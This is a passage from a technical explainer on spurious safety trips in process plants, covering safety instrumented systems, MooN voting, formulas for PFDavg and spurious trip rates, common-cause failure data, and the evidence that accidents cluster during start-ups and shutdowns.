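# Spurious trips and the hazards of shutting down and restarting process plants

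## What is a safety trip, and what makes one spurious?

A safety trip is the automatic shutdown of all or part of a process plant by equipment used only for protection. Refineries, chemical works and gas terminals hold large amounts of flammable, toxic or pressurised material, and a trip is meant to end a disturbance before it causes a fire, an explosion or a release. A trip is spurious if it happens when there is no such hazard. Engineers usually class the faults that cause spurious trips as "safe", because they leave the plant stopped. However, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) point out in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, that a safe failure can lead to lost production, emissions from flaring (the burning-off of gas) and a restart "with all of its potential hazards".

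A safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out a trip and brings the plant to a safe state. It consists of sensors, a logic solver and final elements such as valves, all separate from the plant's normal controls. One SIS usually performs many protective actions, each called a safety instrumented function (SIF). A typical SIF closes the feed to a vessel when the pressure inside gets too high.

### From the sensor to the valve

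*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes such a function part by part. In normal operation, the control system holds the pressure near its target. If the pressure rises past a first threshold, "high", an alarm sounds in the control room. If it reaches a second threshold, "high high", the SIF acts.

A dedicated pressure transmitter measures the pressure and sends the reading to the logic solver, a computer built for safety work. When the reading exceeds the high-high setpoint, the logic solver switches off the current to a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve on the air line of the much larger shutdown valve. Without current, the solenoid valve changes position and lets out the air that was holding the shutdown valve open against a spring. The spring then closes the shutdown valve, which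 stops the feed.

Real safety functions often have redundant components. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a pipeline whose upstream pipe can take 139 bar and whose downstream pipe can take only 48 bar. Three transmitters measure the pressure, and the function acts when any two of them read 48 bar. This is two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, and the general form, M out of N channels, is written MooN. Two shutdown valves are in series, so either can stop the flow alone.

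An SIS is separate from the normal control system because the control system may be what has failed. A large site has more than one SIS for the same reason. Lundteigen describes a process shutdown system that protects individual units, an emergency shutdown system that acts across the whole facility and can cut its main power, and a fire and gas system. If all three ran on one logic solver, a single fault there could disable all of them.

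### Demands and safe states

A demand is a real hazardous condition that requires a trip. In the vessel example, a demand occurs when the pressure is above the setpoint, whatever the transmitter reads. Demands on most process-plant functions are rare. The standards class a function as "low-demand mode" when demands occur once a year or less on average, and Lundteigen puts process shutdown, emergency shutdown and fire and gas functions in this category. Such a function may go years without a demand.

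The function brings the plant to a safe state, a condition judged safe for the hazard in question. For the vessel, the safe state is a closed feed valve. For oil and gas facilities generally, it is a shutdown, since many of their hazards escalate quickly if the process keeps running. In Lundteigen's other examples, something has to keep running. Some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, because stopping halfway could lead to a runaway. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft has to keep flying to an airport. Moving to the safe state at the wrong moment can also be hazardous, and her example is an airbag that inflates during normal driving. Where no single state is safe in every situation, designers pick the one that suits the most critical operating mode.

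### Failures that stay hidden

A dangerous failure leaves a component unable to do its part in a trip, as when a transmitter freezes at an old reading or a valve sticks open. A safe failure causes a spurious trip or makes one more likely, according to the definition Ye quotes from IEC 61508, the main international standard in the field. The standard's first edition defined safe failures more loosely, so the term could include faults that neither prevent a trip nor make a spurious one more likely, such as a minor oil leak from a valve actuator. Hauge and colleagues classed these faults separately as "non-critical" so that they would not inflate the count of safe failures.

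Either sort of failure is called detected if automatic self-tests find it and undetected if they don't. Hauge and colleagues also count failures that staff happen to notice as detected. According to Lundteigen, self-tests typically catch 80–99% of dangerous failures in safety controllers and 70–90% in sensors, but often none in shutdown valves. A valve that is stuck open looks the same as one that is open because the plant is running. Most safe failures are obvious at once because they trip something.

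For hidden dangerous failures plants rely on the proof test, a periodic test that reveals failures which would otherwise stay hidden until a demand. How often to test follows from a short calculation, which Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, sets out for a single component. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ the time between proof tests. Just after a test the component works. The chance that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. So the chance climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ, the next test and any repair bring it back to zero, and the average over the cycle is half the peak:

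PFDavg ≈ λτ / 2

The average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) is the average chance that a protective function does not work when it is needed. With an illustrative rate of one hidden dangerous failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), PFDavg is about 0.0044, or one failure in roughly 230 demands. Testing every three years raises it to about 0.013.

Hauge and colleagues note that a function can meet its target on average and still miss it late in each test interval, when the chance of failure is highest. They also doubt that proof tests find every fault. A valve that closes in a test may not close against full process pressure, and a technician who applies test pressure directly to the transmitter's diaphragm will not detect a blockage in the line from the vessel.

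### Integrity levels and the two standards

IEC 61508 groups protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For low-demand functions each level is a band of PFDavg:

| Level | PFDavg | Failures per demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
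| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

On the numbers alone, the component in the example would fall in the SIL 2 band if tested yearly and in SIL 1 if tested every three years. A real assessment adds up the contributions of the sensor, logic solver and valve, and IEC 61508 also sets requirements for fault tolerance and design methods. Lundteigen reports that SIL 1 and SIL 2 often suffice in process plants, which have several layers of protection, and that SIL 3 is rarer. Railway signalling has functions at SIL 4 because no other system backs it up.

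None of these bands limits how often a function trips without cause. The spurious trip rate (STR) measures this as the expected number of spurious trips per hour or year. Ye complains that safety engineers often focus so much on the SIL that they overlook the STR, because they consider the failures involved to be only "safe" ones.

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. The second edition, from 2010, is current. The Albanian standards body DPS, in *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, lists Part 2 of the third edition as having reached the final-draft stage on 29 May 2026, and the 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects publication in early 2027. IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry. It covers the whole life of an SIS, from specification to maintenance, and requires designers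 to state a maximum spurious trip rate for each function. The current version of its first part is the 2016 edition with an amendment merged into it (IEC, 2017). The set sold as "IEC 61511:2026" is a bundle of the existing parts (IEC, 2026).

### Why a power cut stops the plant

In the vessel example, the logic solver trips the valve by removing current because electricity, air and signals are easy to lose, and are likely to be lost in an emergency. If the valve needed current to close, a fire that burned through the cable would leave it open just when the plant needed it shut. Because current holds the valve open instead, a cut cable, a blown fuse or a failed air compressor closes it, just as a real trip would.

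Engineers call this arrangement de-energise-to-trip. It is the most common form of fail-safe design, in which a device goes to its safe state when certain foreseeable faults occur. It also compensates for the poor self-testing of valves. Designers cannot easily detect a fault in a valve, so they try to make the likely faults close it. Some functions are instead energise-to-trip, and these need batteries or stored hydraulic pressure to act reliably. Hauge and colleagues point out that loss of hydraulic supply to a valve actuator is a dangerous failure in an energise-to-trip function but a safe failure in a de-energise-to-trip one.

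The drawback is that the same cut cable also stops the plant when there is no hazard. Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016) observe in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* that most of these systems shut the process down when they lose power or when particular components fail, which can make them prone to spurious activation. Lundteigen calls the higher trip rate a consequence of putting safety ahead of production. That is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out the hazards of the restart.

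### Component, function, process

In practice, "spurious trip", "nuisance trip" and "false trip" can each mean several things. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguished three events that occur without a demand. A spurious operation is the activation of a single SIS component, a spurious trip is the activation of a whole function, and a spurious shutdown is a partial or full stop of the process.

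In Ye's pipeline, a spurious operation does not always cause a spurious trip. If one of the three transmitters wrongly reads 60 bar, that is a spurious operation, but the function does not trip because it needs two. If a second transmitter does the same before technicians have repaired the first, the function trips. The valves are in series, so if one closes by itself, the flow stops at once, and the spurious operation is also a spurious trip.

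A spurious trip does not always stop the process. For example, a function that starts fire pumps can activate without a demand while production continues. A process can also shut down when there is no demand and no fault in the SIS, because a pump has broken or an operator has made a mistake.

The distinction matters when reading failure statistics, because component failures can far outnumber plant stops. Sources also label spurious activations differently. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, OREDA, a reliability database from the offshore oil and gas industry, treats them as critical failures because of the lost production, whereas IEC 61508 treats them as safe.

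### What sets off a spurious trip

The obvious cause of a spurious trip is a component failure, such as a transmitter drifting upwards until it crosses the setpoint or the coil in a solenoid valve burning out. Less obviously, detecting a dangerous failure can also cause one. When a self-test finds that a transmitter is no longer reliable, designers may have the function trip at once instead of raising an alarm and waiting for a repair. Detection makes the fault harmless, but the plant still stops without a demand. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore include detected dangerous failures in the spurious trip rate wherever the system responds this way.

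Loss of instrument air, hydraulic pressure or electrical power is a separate cause of spurious trips because it comes from outside any one safety function. Many functions share these supplies, so one failed compressor can close valves across a site. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or falsely triggers several redundant channels together. A spare transmitter or valve doesn't help if it depends on the same supply as the original.

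A false demand is a signal that working equipment responds to as if it were a hazard. The slides give two examples involving flame detectors. In one, the detector picks up reflected sunlight. In the other, it correctly detects a flame, but the flame comes from a welder's torch, so the stop is unnecessary. A function can trip on a false demand only if it is working, so Lundteigen and Rausand multiply the rate of false demands by the probability that the function can act. They then drop this probability from the formula because it is normally very close to one.

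Human error during maintenance can cause either kind of failure. Hauge and colleagues mention a protective loop left in override after the work is finished, and an isolation valve left closed, which cuts the sensor off from the process. Both are dangerous failures. A calibration error can cause either kind. If a pressure transmitter reads too low, the plant will trip late or never, and if it reads too high, the plant may trip during normal running. Technicians can also trip a healthy plant by working on the wrong instrument.

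Deliberate interference is rarer, and the best-known case was discovered because it caused a trip. In 2017, safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia went to their safe state and shut down the process, although nothing was wrong with it. Investigators found that intruders had gained access to the computer engineers used to program the controllers and had been trying to load their own code. The security company FireEye, which made the case public that December and named the malware Triton, reported that a check between the controllers' redundant processors had failed. It concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage.

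This trip was spurious by the definition above, because there was no demand from the process. It was also useful because it exposed an attack on the safety controllers. A crew that dismissed it as a nuisance trip and restarted could have been running the plant with those controllers under an attacker's influence.

### The words for stopping and starting

During start-up, a plant goes from stopped to steady running. Shutdown is the reverse, whether operators plan it or a trip forces it. A turnaround is a planned shutdown of a unit for major maintenance. Transient operation is any period when a plant is moving between states or away from steady running, including start-ups, shutdowns, equipment switching and process upsets. A spurious shutdown puts the plant through at least two transients, the stop and the restart. Lundteigen and Rausand's reasons for concern about spurious trips include the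 stress that both transients place on equipment and the higher risk of a hazardous event during start-up.

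## Why does stronger protection bring more spurious trips, and how does voting help?

Any device that can stop a plant can also stop it by mistake, so adding protective devices usually adds spurious trips. The number depends on how the channels combine. A channel is a set of parts that must all work for one measurement or one action, such as a transmitter and the thin pipe that connects it to the process. Rausand and Lundteigen (2017) warn, in their solutions to the exercises for a reliability textbook, that giving a function a higher integrity level than it needs is costly and "not necessarily the safest approach".

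### Two valves in one pipe

The two shutdown valves in series on Ye's pipeline fail to protect it only if both stick open, but either one can interrupt production by closing when it shouldn't. Suppose each valve has a 1 in 100 chance of sticking when needed and closes falsely once in 50 years. If the valves fail independently, both stick in 1 demand out of 10,000, a hundredth of the rate for a single valve, but false closures stop the flow about once in 25 years, twice as often as with one valve.

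Suppose instead that the pipe splits into two parallel branches with one valve in each. Both valves must close to stop the flow. One false closure leaves the other branch open, so false stops become rare. But the protection fails if either valve sticks open, so this pair is about twice as likely as a single valve to fail when needed.

Ye draws each case as a reliability block diagram, in which a system works as long as an unbroken path of working parts joins its two ends. The two valves in series are drawn as alternative paths in the diagram for stopping the flow, since either valve can stop it, but on a single path in the diagram for keeping the flow going, since both must stay open. He insists on a separate diagram for each purpose because "working" means "able to close" in the first and "not closing by itself" in the second.

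### The mirror-image rule

The same reasoning applies to any voting arrangement. A group that trips when M of its N channels signal a trip will also trip on M false signals, so at least N−M+1 channels must give no false signal to avoid a spurious trip. Ye's rule is therefore that an MooN arrangement for safety becomes an (N−M+1)ooN arrangement for avoiding spurious trips. For example, if five sensors vote 2oo5, at least four must give no false signal.

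Lundteigen and Rausand express this as fault tolerance. An MooN group can still trip on demand after dangerous failures in up to N−M channels, and it can receive up to M−1 false signals without tripping.

| Arrangement | Dangerous failures tolerated | False signals tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1oo2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2oo2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1oo3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2oo3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2oo4 | 2 | 1 |
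| 3oo4 | 1 | 2 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to N−1. Two channels can therefore tolerate only one failure, and the designer has to choose which kind. The smallest arrangement that survives one failure of either kind is therefore 2oo3, which has three channels.

### From the rule to the formulas

As before, λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and τ is the time between proof tests. The probability that a given channel has failed by time t after a test is about λt.

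A 1oo2 group fails on demand only if both channels have failed, which has a probability of (λt)² at time t. The average of this over the test interval is (λτ)²/3. Multiplying the two channels' averages would give (λτ)²/4, which is too low because the channels' failure probabilities peak together, just before the test. A 2oo2 group fails if either channel has failed, so its average is λτ, twice that of a single channel. A 2oo3 group fails if any of its three pairs of channels has failed, which gives 3(λt)² at time t and (λτ)² on average.

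Let λs be the rate of spurious operations of one channel and MDT the mean downtime, the average time until technicians have found and repaired a channel that has given a false signal. A single channel trips spuriously at the rate λs and a 1oo2 pair at 2λs. A 2oo2 pair trips spuriously only if the second channel also gives a false signal before the first is repaired. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore multiply the rate of initial false signals, 2λs, by the chance of a second one during the downtime, λs × MDT, which gives 2λs² × MDT. In a 2oo3 group, the initial rate is 3λs and either of the two remaining channels can give the second signal, so the result is 6λs² × MDT.

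The chance that two failures overlap depends heavily on how long the first goes unnoticed. A dangerous failure can stay hidden for up to a year, and a second can occur at any time in that period. A false signal is usually noticed at once, so a second would have to occur within a day or so to overlap with it.

So far the channels have failed independently. The usual correction for common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which splits each failure rate into an independent part, (1−β)λ, and a shared part, βλ, that affects all the channels together. With that correction, the formulas Ye gives or draws on are:

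| Arrangement | PFDavg | STR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | λτ/2 | λs |
| 1oo2 | [(1−β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2 | 2λs |
| 2oo2 | λτ | 2[(1−β)λs]² × MDT + βλs |
| 2oo3 | [(1−β)λτ]² + βλτ/2 | 6[(1−β)λs]² × MDT + βλs |

There is no β where a single failure is already enough, as with a stuck channel in 2oo2 or a false signal in 1oo2. For any other arrangement, with C(N, k) as the number of ways to choose k channels out of N:

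PFDavg ≈ C(N, N−M+1) × [(1−β)λτ]^(N−M+1) / (N−M+2) + βλτ/2

STR ≈ M × C(N, M) × [(1−β)λs]^M × MDT^(M−1) + βλs

Ye had to derive the STR formula himself from the formulas for dangerous failures, because neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 includes one.

### A worked example

The values below are illustrative. Each channel has one dangerous undetected failure and two spurious operations per million hours. Technicians test each channel once a year (8,760 hours) and repair it within 24 hours of a false signal. Common causes account for 5% of both kinds of failure. The last column scales the result to a site with 200 such functions.

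| Arrangement | PFDavg | Failures on demand | Spurious trips per year | Spurious trips per year, 200 functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 230 | 0.0175 | 3.5 |
| 1oo2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 4,100 | 0.035 | 7.0 |
| 2oo2 | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 110 | 0.0009 | 0.18 |
| 2oo3 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 3,500 | 0.0009 | 0.18 |

Going from one channel to 1oo2 makes a failure on demand 18 times less likely but doubles the spurious trips. Going from one channel to 2oo2 cuts the spurious trips by a factor of 20 but doubles the failures on demand. The 2oo3 group comes within about 20% of 1oo2 on protection and within half a percent of 2oo2 on spurious trips. It is better than a single channel on both measures, but it needs two more channels to be bought, tested and repaired.

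If a 1oo2 function trips spuriously once in 28 years, a site with 200 of them has about seven spurious trips a year, each followed by a restart. Lundteigen and Rausand treat spurious trips as a Poisson process, meaning that they occur independently at a steady average rate. On that assumption, the site with 1oo2 functions has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a year without a spurious trip, while the site with 2oo3 functions has an 84% chance. Whether seven restarts a year add more risk than the extra protection removes depends on how dangerous each restart is and how often real demands occur.

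### Common cause sets the floor

If channels failed only independently, the 2oo3 group in the example would trip spuriously about once in 200,000 years. With the 5% common-cause share, it trips spuriously about once in 1,100 years, so common-cause failures account for more than 99% of its spurious trips. They also account for about three quarters of its PFDavg and about nine tenths of the 1oo2 pair's.

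More channels hardly help after that. A fourth channel, with 2oo4 voting, lowers PFDavg only from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, and no number of extra channels can bring PFDavg below the common-cause term, βλτ/2. Repair time also has little effect on the spurious trip rate. If a spare part took 30 days to arrive instead of one, the 2oo3 rate would rise only from 0.0009 to 0.0010 a year. Testing every six months would halve the common-cause term in PFDavg. It would not change the spurious trip rate in these formulas, although technicians do sometimes trip a plant while testing.

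The result depends heavily on β, and for a long time the oil and gas industry had little data on it. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, explain that earlier values came mostly from expert judgement and from nuclear plants. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations, discussed the failures with operating staff, and sorted them into independent and common-cause failures. They propose β values of 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for process transmitters, up from 5% and 6% in the previous SINTEF data handbook. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had far more than the average.

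With β at 15%, PFDavg in the example rises to 6.8 × 10⁻⁴ for 1oo2 and 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ for 2oo3, between two and three times the earlier figures. The effect on spurious trips is less certain, because the field study counted only dangerous undetected failures. Lundteigen and Rausand argue that spurious operations need their own β. For instance, a stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early, whereas a loss of instrument air closes every valve on the line. If β for spurious operations were also 15%, the 200 functions with 2oo3 voting would have about one spurious trip every two years instead of one every six.

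The beta-factor model also underestimates common-cause failures in 2oo3 groups. It assumes that every shared cause affects all the channels, so it gives a 2oo3 group the same common-cause term as a 1oo2 pair. In reality, some causes affect only two of the three channels, which is enough to make a 2oo3 group fail. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, the current SINTEF data handbook, define β for a pair of components and multiply it by a factor for other arrangements, such as 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2.0 for 2oo3. These two factors are consistent with each other. Three channels form three pairs, and if half the causes that disable a pair also disable the third channel, counting each cause only once gives a total of 2β.

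With the factor of 2.0 and β back at 5%, the 2oo3 group has a PFDavg of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice that of the 1oo2 pair, and 0.0018 spurious trips a year, twice as many as 2oo2. It is still much better than a single channel on both measures. If β is also 15%, its PFDavg reaches 1.4 × 10⁻³, in the SIL 2 band, while the 1oo2 pair stays in SIL 3. So 2oo3 can be relied on to protect nearly as well as 1oo2 only where few causes can affect two of the three channels. Its advantage in spurious trips remains even with both pessimistic assumptions, at about 0.005 a year against 0.035 for 1oo2.

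### When a detected fault also trips the plant

How much detected dangerous failures add to the spurious trip rate depends on how the logic solver responds to them. Designers have at least three options. The logic solver can raise an alarm and leave the function running until the repair. It can count the faulty channel as a vote to trip. Or it can run the function on its healthy channels and trip only when detected faults have left the function unable to act.

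For a function that trips on detected faults, Ye adds their rate, λDD, to the rate of safe failures and uses the sum as λs in all his formulas. This treats each detected fault as a vote to trip. Lundteigen and Rausand instead calculate the rate at which detected faults disable the function, which takes N−M+1 faulty channels at once because the group can lose N−M and still work. The table gives the spurious trips per year in the example if each channel also has two detected dangerous failures per million hours, again an illustrative figure.

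| Arrangement | Alarm only | Detected fault counts as a vote | Trip when detected faults disable the function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 1oo2 | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.036 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.036 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |

The choice of rule matters most for two-channel groups. In a 1oo2 pair, counting a fault as a vote trips the plant immediately, although the other channel could still have protected it. In a 2oo2 pair, one faulty channel leaves the function unable to act, so tripping whenever the function is disabled loses nearly all the reduction in spurious trips that 2oo2 was meant to provide. A 2oo3 group has the same spurious trip rate under both rules, because either way it takes two faults to trip the plant.

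Tripping the plant on a detected fault often adds little protection. If a single channel raises an alarm instead and technicians repair it within 24 hours, the chance that it is under repair when a demand occurs is λDD × MDT, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly 1% of the 4.4 × 10⁻³ that hidden failures contribute, and tripping to avoid it doubles the spurious trips. The case for tripping is stronger if repair takes 30 days, because the chance then rises to 1.4 × 10⁻³, about a third of the hidden-failure figure. Hauge and colleagues also point out in the SINTEF method handbook that the alarm works only if an operator responds to it.

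Better diagnostics can therefore increase spurious trips. Suppose new self-tests on a single channel catch half of the failures that used to stay hidden until the next proof test. PFDavg falls by about half. But if the function trips on detection, each failure the tests catch now stops the plant, and the spurious trip rate rises by about a quarter.

### Why valves limit the gain from extra sensors

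The example treated each function as a single group of channels. A real function has sensors, a logic solver and valves, and its spurious trip rate is the sum of theirs. In a function like the one on Ye's pipeline, with three transmitters voting 2oo3 and two valves in series, the transmitters would contribute 0.0009 spurious trips a year and the valves 0.035 if every device had the example's spurious rate. Replacing a single transmitter with the 2oo3 group cuts the transmitters' contribution by 95%, but it cuts the total for transmitters and valves by only a third, from about 0.053 to 0.036. Two hundred such functions would together trip spuriously about seven times a year. The figure of 0.2 holds only if each whole function, valves included, trips spuriously as rarely as a 2oo3 group.

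*Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (Jahanian, Parker and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from the power industry with the same pattern. The modelled function shuts off the gas to a boiler when the water in its steam drum gets too low. Three level transmitters vote 2oo3, and a detected sensor fault counts as a vote. The gas side has two block valves for the main burner, two for the ignition burner and a main isolation valve, and the boiler trips if any of the five closes by itself. The model gives 4.75 spurious trips per million hours, or one in about 24 years. The valves account for 4.4 of these, about 93%, and the relays that drive them for most of the rest. The sensors contribute at most 0.15.

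The main isolation valve accounts for 1.2, a quarter of the total. It is included because gas has to pass through it, but it isn't part of the protection, since operators close it only for planned outages.

In the model, even the sensors' small contribution to spurious trips comes almost entirely from one fault that the voting doesn't cover. The drum pressure can range from 1 to 100 bar, which changes the density of the water, so the program uses a pressure measurement to correct all three level readings. There are two pressure transmitters, but the program uses the first unless a self-test has flagged it as faulty. If that transmitter reads low without being flagged, it shifts all three level readings together and the boiler trips, so the 2oo3 level measurement behaves as 1oo1 for this fault. If the same transmitter reads high, it can hide a real low level.

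Voting is harder to apply to valves than to sensors. A logic solver can discard one reading that disagrees with two others, but gas can't flow past a closed valve. A plant needs a parallel branch to tolerate one false closure, and each branch needs two valves in series to keep the protection of a single pair. The plant then has four valves to test instead of two.

### How far to trust the numbers

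Calculating PFDavg is the least of the problems. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, calculated it for 1oo1, 1oo2 and 2oo3 groups with approximate equations and with three more elaborate methods: fault trees, Markov models (which track the system's moves between states) and Petri net simulations. With low failure rates, all the methods agreed to within about 1%. For a 2oo3 group, for example, the equations gave 5.49 × 10⁻⁴ and the simulation 5.47 × 10⁻⁴. With high failure rates, outside the range where the approximation holds, the equations gave values up to 28.5% too high, which is an error on the cautious side.

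Their equations were longer than the ones above because they allowed for proof tests that miss some failures. In the 2oo3 case just mentioned, tests every six months found 90% of the hidden failures, and the other 10% could remain hidden for the full eight years of the calculation. The short formula, which holds only for perfect tests, gives about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the same group, a third of the correct value. Here, a wrong assumption about the tests causes a much larger error than the choice of method.

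Spurious trip formulas have had less scrutiny and agree less with each other. For a 1oo2 pair, Lundteigen and Rausand list three versions of the contribution from spurious operations: (2−β)λs in their textbook, 2λs in the SINTEF method and (2+β)λs in a technical report from the American automation society ISA. The textbook version is the most logical, since a shared cause that closes both valves stops the plant only once. The versions differ by only a few percent. Ye found a more serious mistake in an ISA report, which uses the wrong mirror image for 2oo4, and he notes that the oil company Saudi Aramco took its formulas from there. Jigar and colleagues found weaknesses in the existing formulas and proposed new ones. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (Qi, Kan and colleagues, 2020) does the same, with formulas that cover any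 voting arrangement.

Ye also assumes that staff quickly notice every spurious operation. If a transmitter in a 2oo3 group could keep giving a false high reading until the yearly test, the spurious trip rate in the example would roughly double, to 0.0017 a year. An alarm that sounds when the transmitters disagree, like the one on the boiler's level signals, makes quick repair a more reasonable assumption.

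Counting errors can affect a result as much as the choice of formula. For the boiler, one calculation by Jahanian and colleagues gave a probability of dangerous failure of 1.88 × 10⁻³ and another gave 1.0 × 10⁻³, from the same system and nearly the same data. They attribute the difference to how the software handles events that appear in several failure combinations. The arithmetic supports this, because the higher figure includes the pressure transmitter fault three times, once for each pair of level transmitters, and including it only once lowers the total to 1.0 × 10⁻³. The paper also gives a spurious trip rate of 1.33 × 10⁻³ per hour for the sensors alone, which can't be right when the total for the whole function is 4.75 × 10⁻⁶.

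The failure rates are the weakest part of the estimate. Jahanian and colleagues used manufacturers' figures for the logic solver, relays and valves. According to the SINTEF method handbook, such figures are often ten or more times lower than the rates seen in plants, partly because manufacturers leave out failures that come from installation and operation. The estimate of one spurious trip in 24 years may therefore be optimistic.

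Field data are better, and the SINTEF data handbook has a lot of them. Ottermo and colleagues drew on 54 facilities, most of them Norwegian and offshore, where specialists had classified some 30,000 maintenance records by hand. The table below gives their best estimates for transmitters, with the last column calculated from the safe failure rate.

| Transmitter | Safe failures per million hours | Dangerous undetected failures per million hours | Years between safe failures of one device |
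| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 0.3 | 0.1 | 380 |
| Pressure | 0.58 | 0.48 | 200 |
| Flow | 2.7 | 1.4 | 42 |
| Level | 4.2 | 1.9 | 27 |

The example's rate of two spurious operations per million hours is thus about three times the rate for a pressure transmitter and half the rate for a level transmitter. Rates also differ widely between sites. For level transmitters, the rate of dangerous undetected failures ran from 1.1 per million hours at one facility to 7.2 at another, although the 7.2 comes from only two failures. The handbook's average for these devices roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2021 editions. Ottermo and colleagues attribute this mainly to more data and to the challenge of measuring level in difficult applications.

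The rates for safe failures are less certain than those for dangerous failures. For level transmitters, Ottermo and colleagues roughly kept the 2013 edition's split between safe and dangerous failures, so the figure of 4.2 is partly an assumption carried forward. They also counted component failures, not trips of whole functions, so their data can supply inputs for predicting the spurious trip rate but can't confirm the prediction. Jahanian and colleagues checked their prediction against another model, not against the boiler's trip records.

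The method handbook describes calculated results as a basis for comparing designs and following trends, not as the true values. It makes sense to read the worked example the same way. A real site could easily have three or twenty trips a year rather than the calculated seven, but 2oo3 transmitters trip far less often than 1oo2 ones under every assumption tried above.

A plant can check its own spurious trip rate because spurious trips are obvious when they happen. If a site correctly predicts 0.18 spurious trips a year from its 200 functions, the chance of having three in the first year is below 1 in 1,000. Checking PFDavg takes much longer because the plant has to wait for proof tests and real demands to reveal failures that are rare by design.

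## How strong is the evidence that accidents cluster in start-ups and shutdowns?

Spurious trips are a safety problem mainly if the restarts after them are dangerous. Process-safety specialists widely believe they are, and accident counts partly support this. In a plant that runs continuously, a major accident is considerably more likely during an hour of start-up than during an hour of steady running. How much more likely is uncertain, because the people who counted the accidents did not count the hours plants spend starting up. There is much less evidence on planned shutdowns, and very little of the evidence overall deals specifically with restarts after a trip.

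### Two much-quoted figures

The two best-known figures appear in the opening paragraph of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's (CSB) *Safety Digest* on start-ups and shutdowns. According to the digest, process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation, and 50% of incidents in refining occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

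CSB took the first figure from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored American body. The guideline's source was the 14th edition (1992) of the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan's review of large property losses. So the figure was about 26 years old when J. J. Keller's *Startups, shutdowns, and other infrequent events* (2018), a compliance company's notice about the new digest, repeated it as CCPS data.

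*Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising* (Krembs and Connolly, 1990) describes the review's 12th edition, which covered the 150 largest losses in the 30 years to January 1989. Of these, 36 (24%) happened outside normal operation, meaning during start-up, shutdown, a turnaround or maintenance on a running plant. If plants spent about 6% of their time in those conditions, the losses occurred at about five times the hourly rate of normal operation. This may be where the "five times" figure came from, but that is only a guess, since the 14th edition would have covered later losses as well. If the guess is right, the figure applies to all of those conditions, not just start-up.

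The 24% is hard to interpret. Krembs and Connolly report that in some of the 36 losses, operators had already noticed a leak or an upset and were shutting the process down when it escalated. In those cases the shutdown was a response to the accident, not its cause. Most of the 36 also occurred in chemical and petrochemical plants, where batch operation is common. A batch plant starts and stops with every batch, so it can easily spend more than 6% of its time doing so.

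In the same paragraph of the digest, CSB credits CCPS with finding that a majority of incidents occur during start-up. This is compatible with "five times more often" only if start-up takes at least a fifth as long as normal running, or about two months a year, which is far more than a continuous plant needs. An earlier CCPS count doesn't support a majority either. *Startup Hazards* (2005), a one-page bulletin for plant staff, reports that three of the 38 major incidents CSB had investigated since 1998 happened during the start-up of continuous equipment. Those three killed 22 people, 15 of them at BP's Texas City refinery. CCPS adds that other incidents happened while batch processes were starting up, but doesn't say how many.

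CSB attributes the 50% figure to "a 2010 study of incidents in the refining industry". That source is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing by Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil Chemical. The article is mostly about how to run a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured team review of how each part of a process could deviate, on start-up and shutdown procedures. Ostrowski and Keim write that a typical refining or petrochemical site spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, yet more than 50% of process safety incidents occur then. They did not count any incidents themselves, but cite three 1998 papers by a consultant, I. M. Duguid, on the oil, chemical and petrochemical industries. A later news report in Safety+Health, *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’*, describes the article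 as "a 2010 study led by ExxonMobil".

### Duguid's thousand incidents

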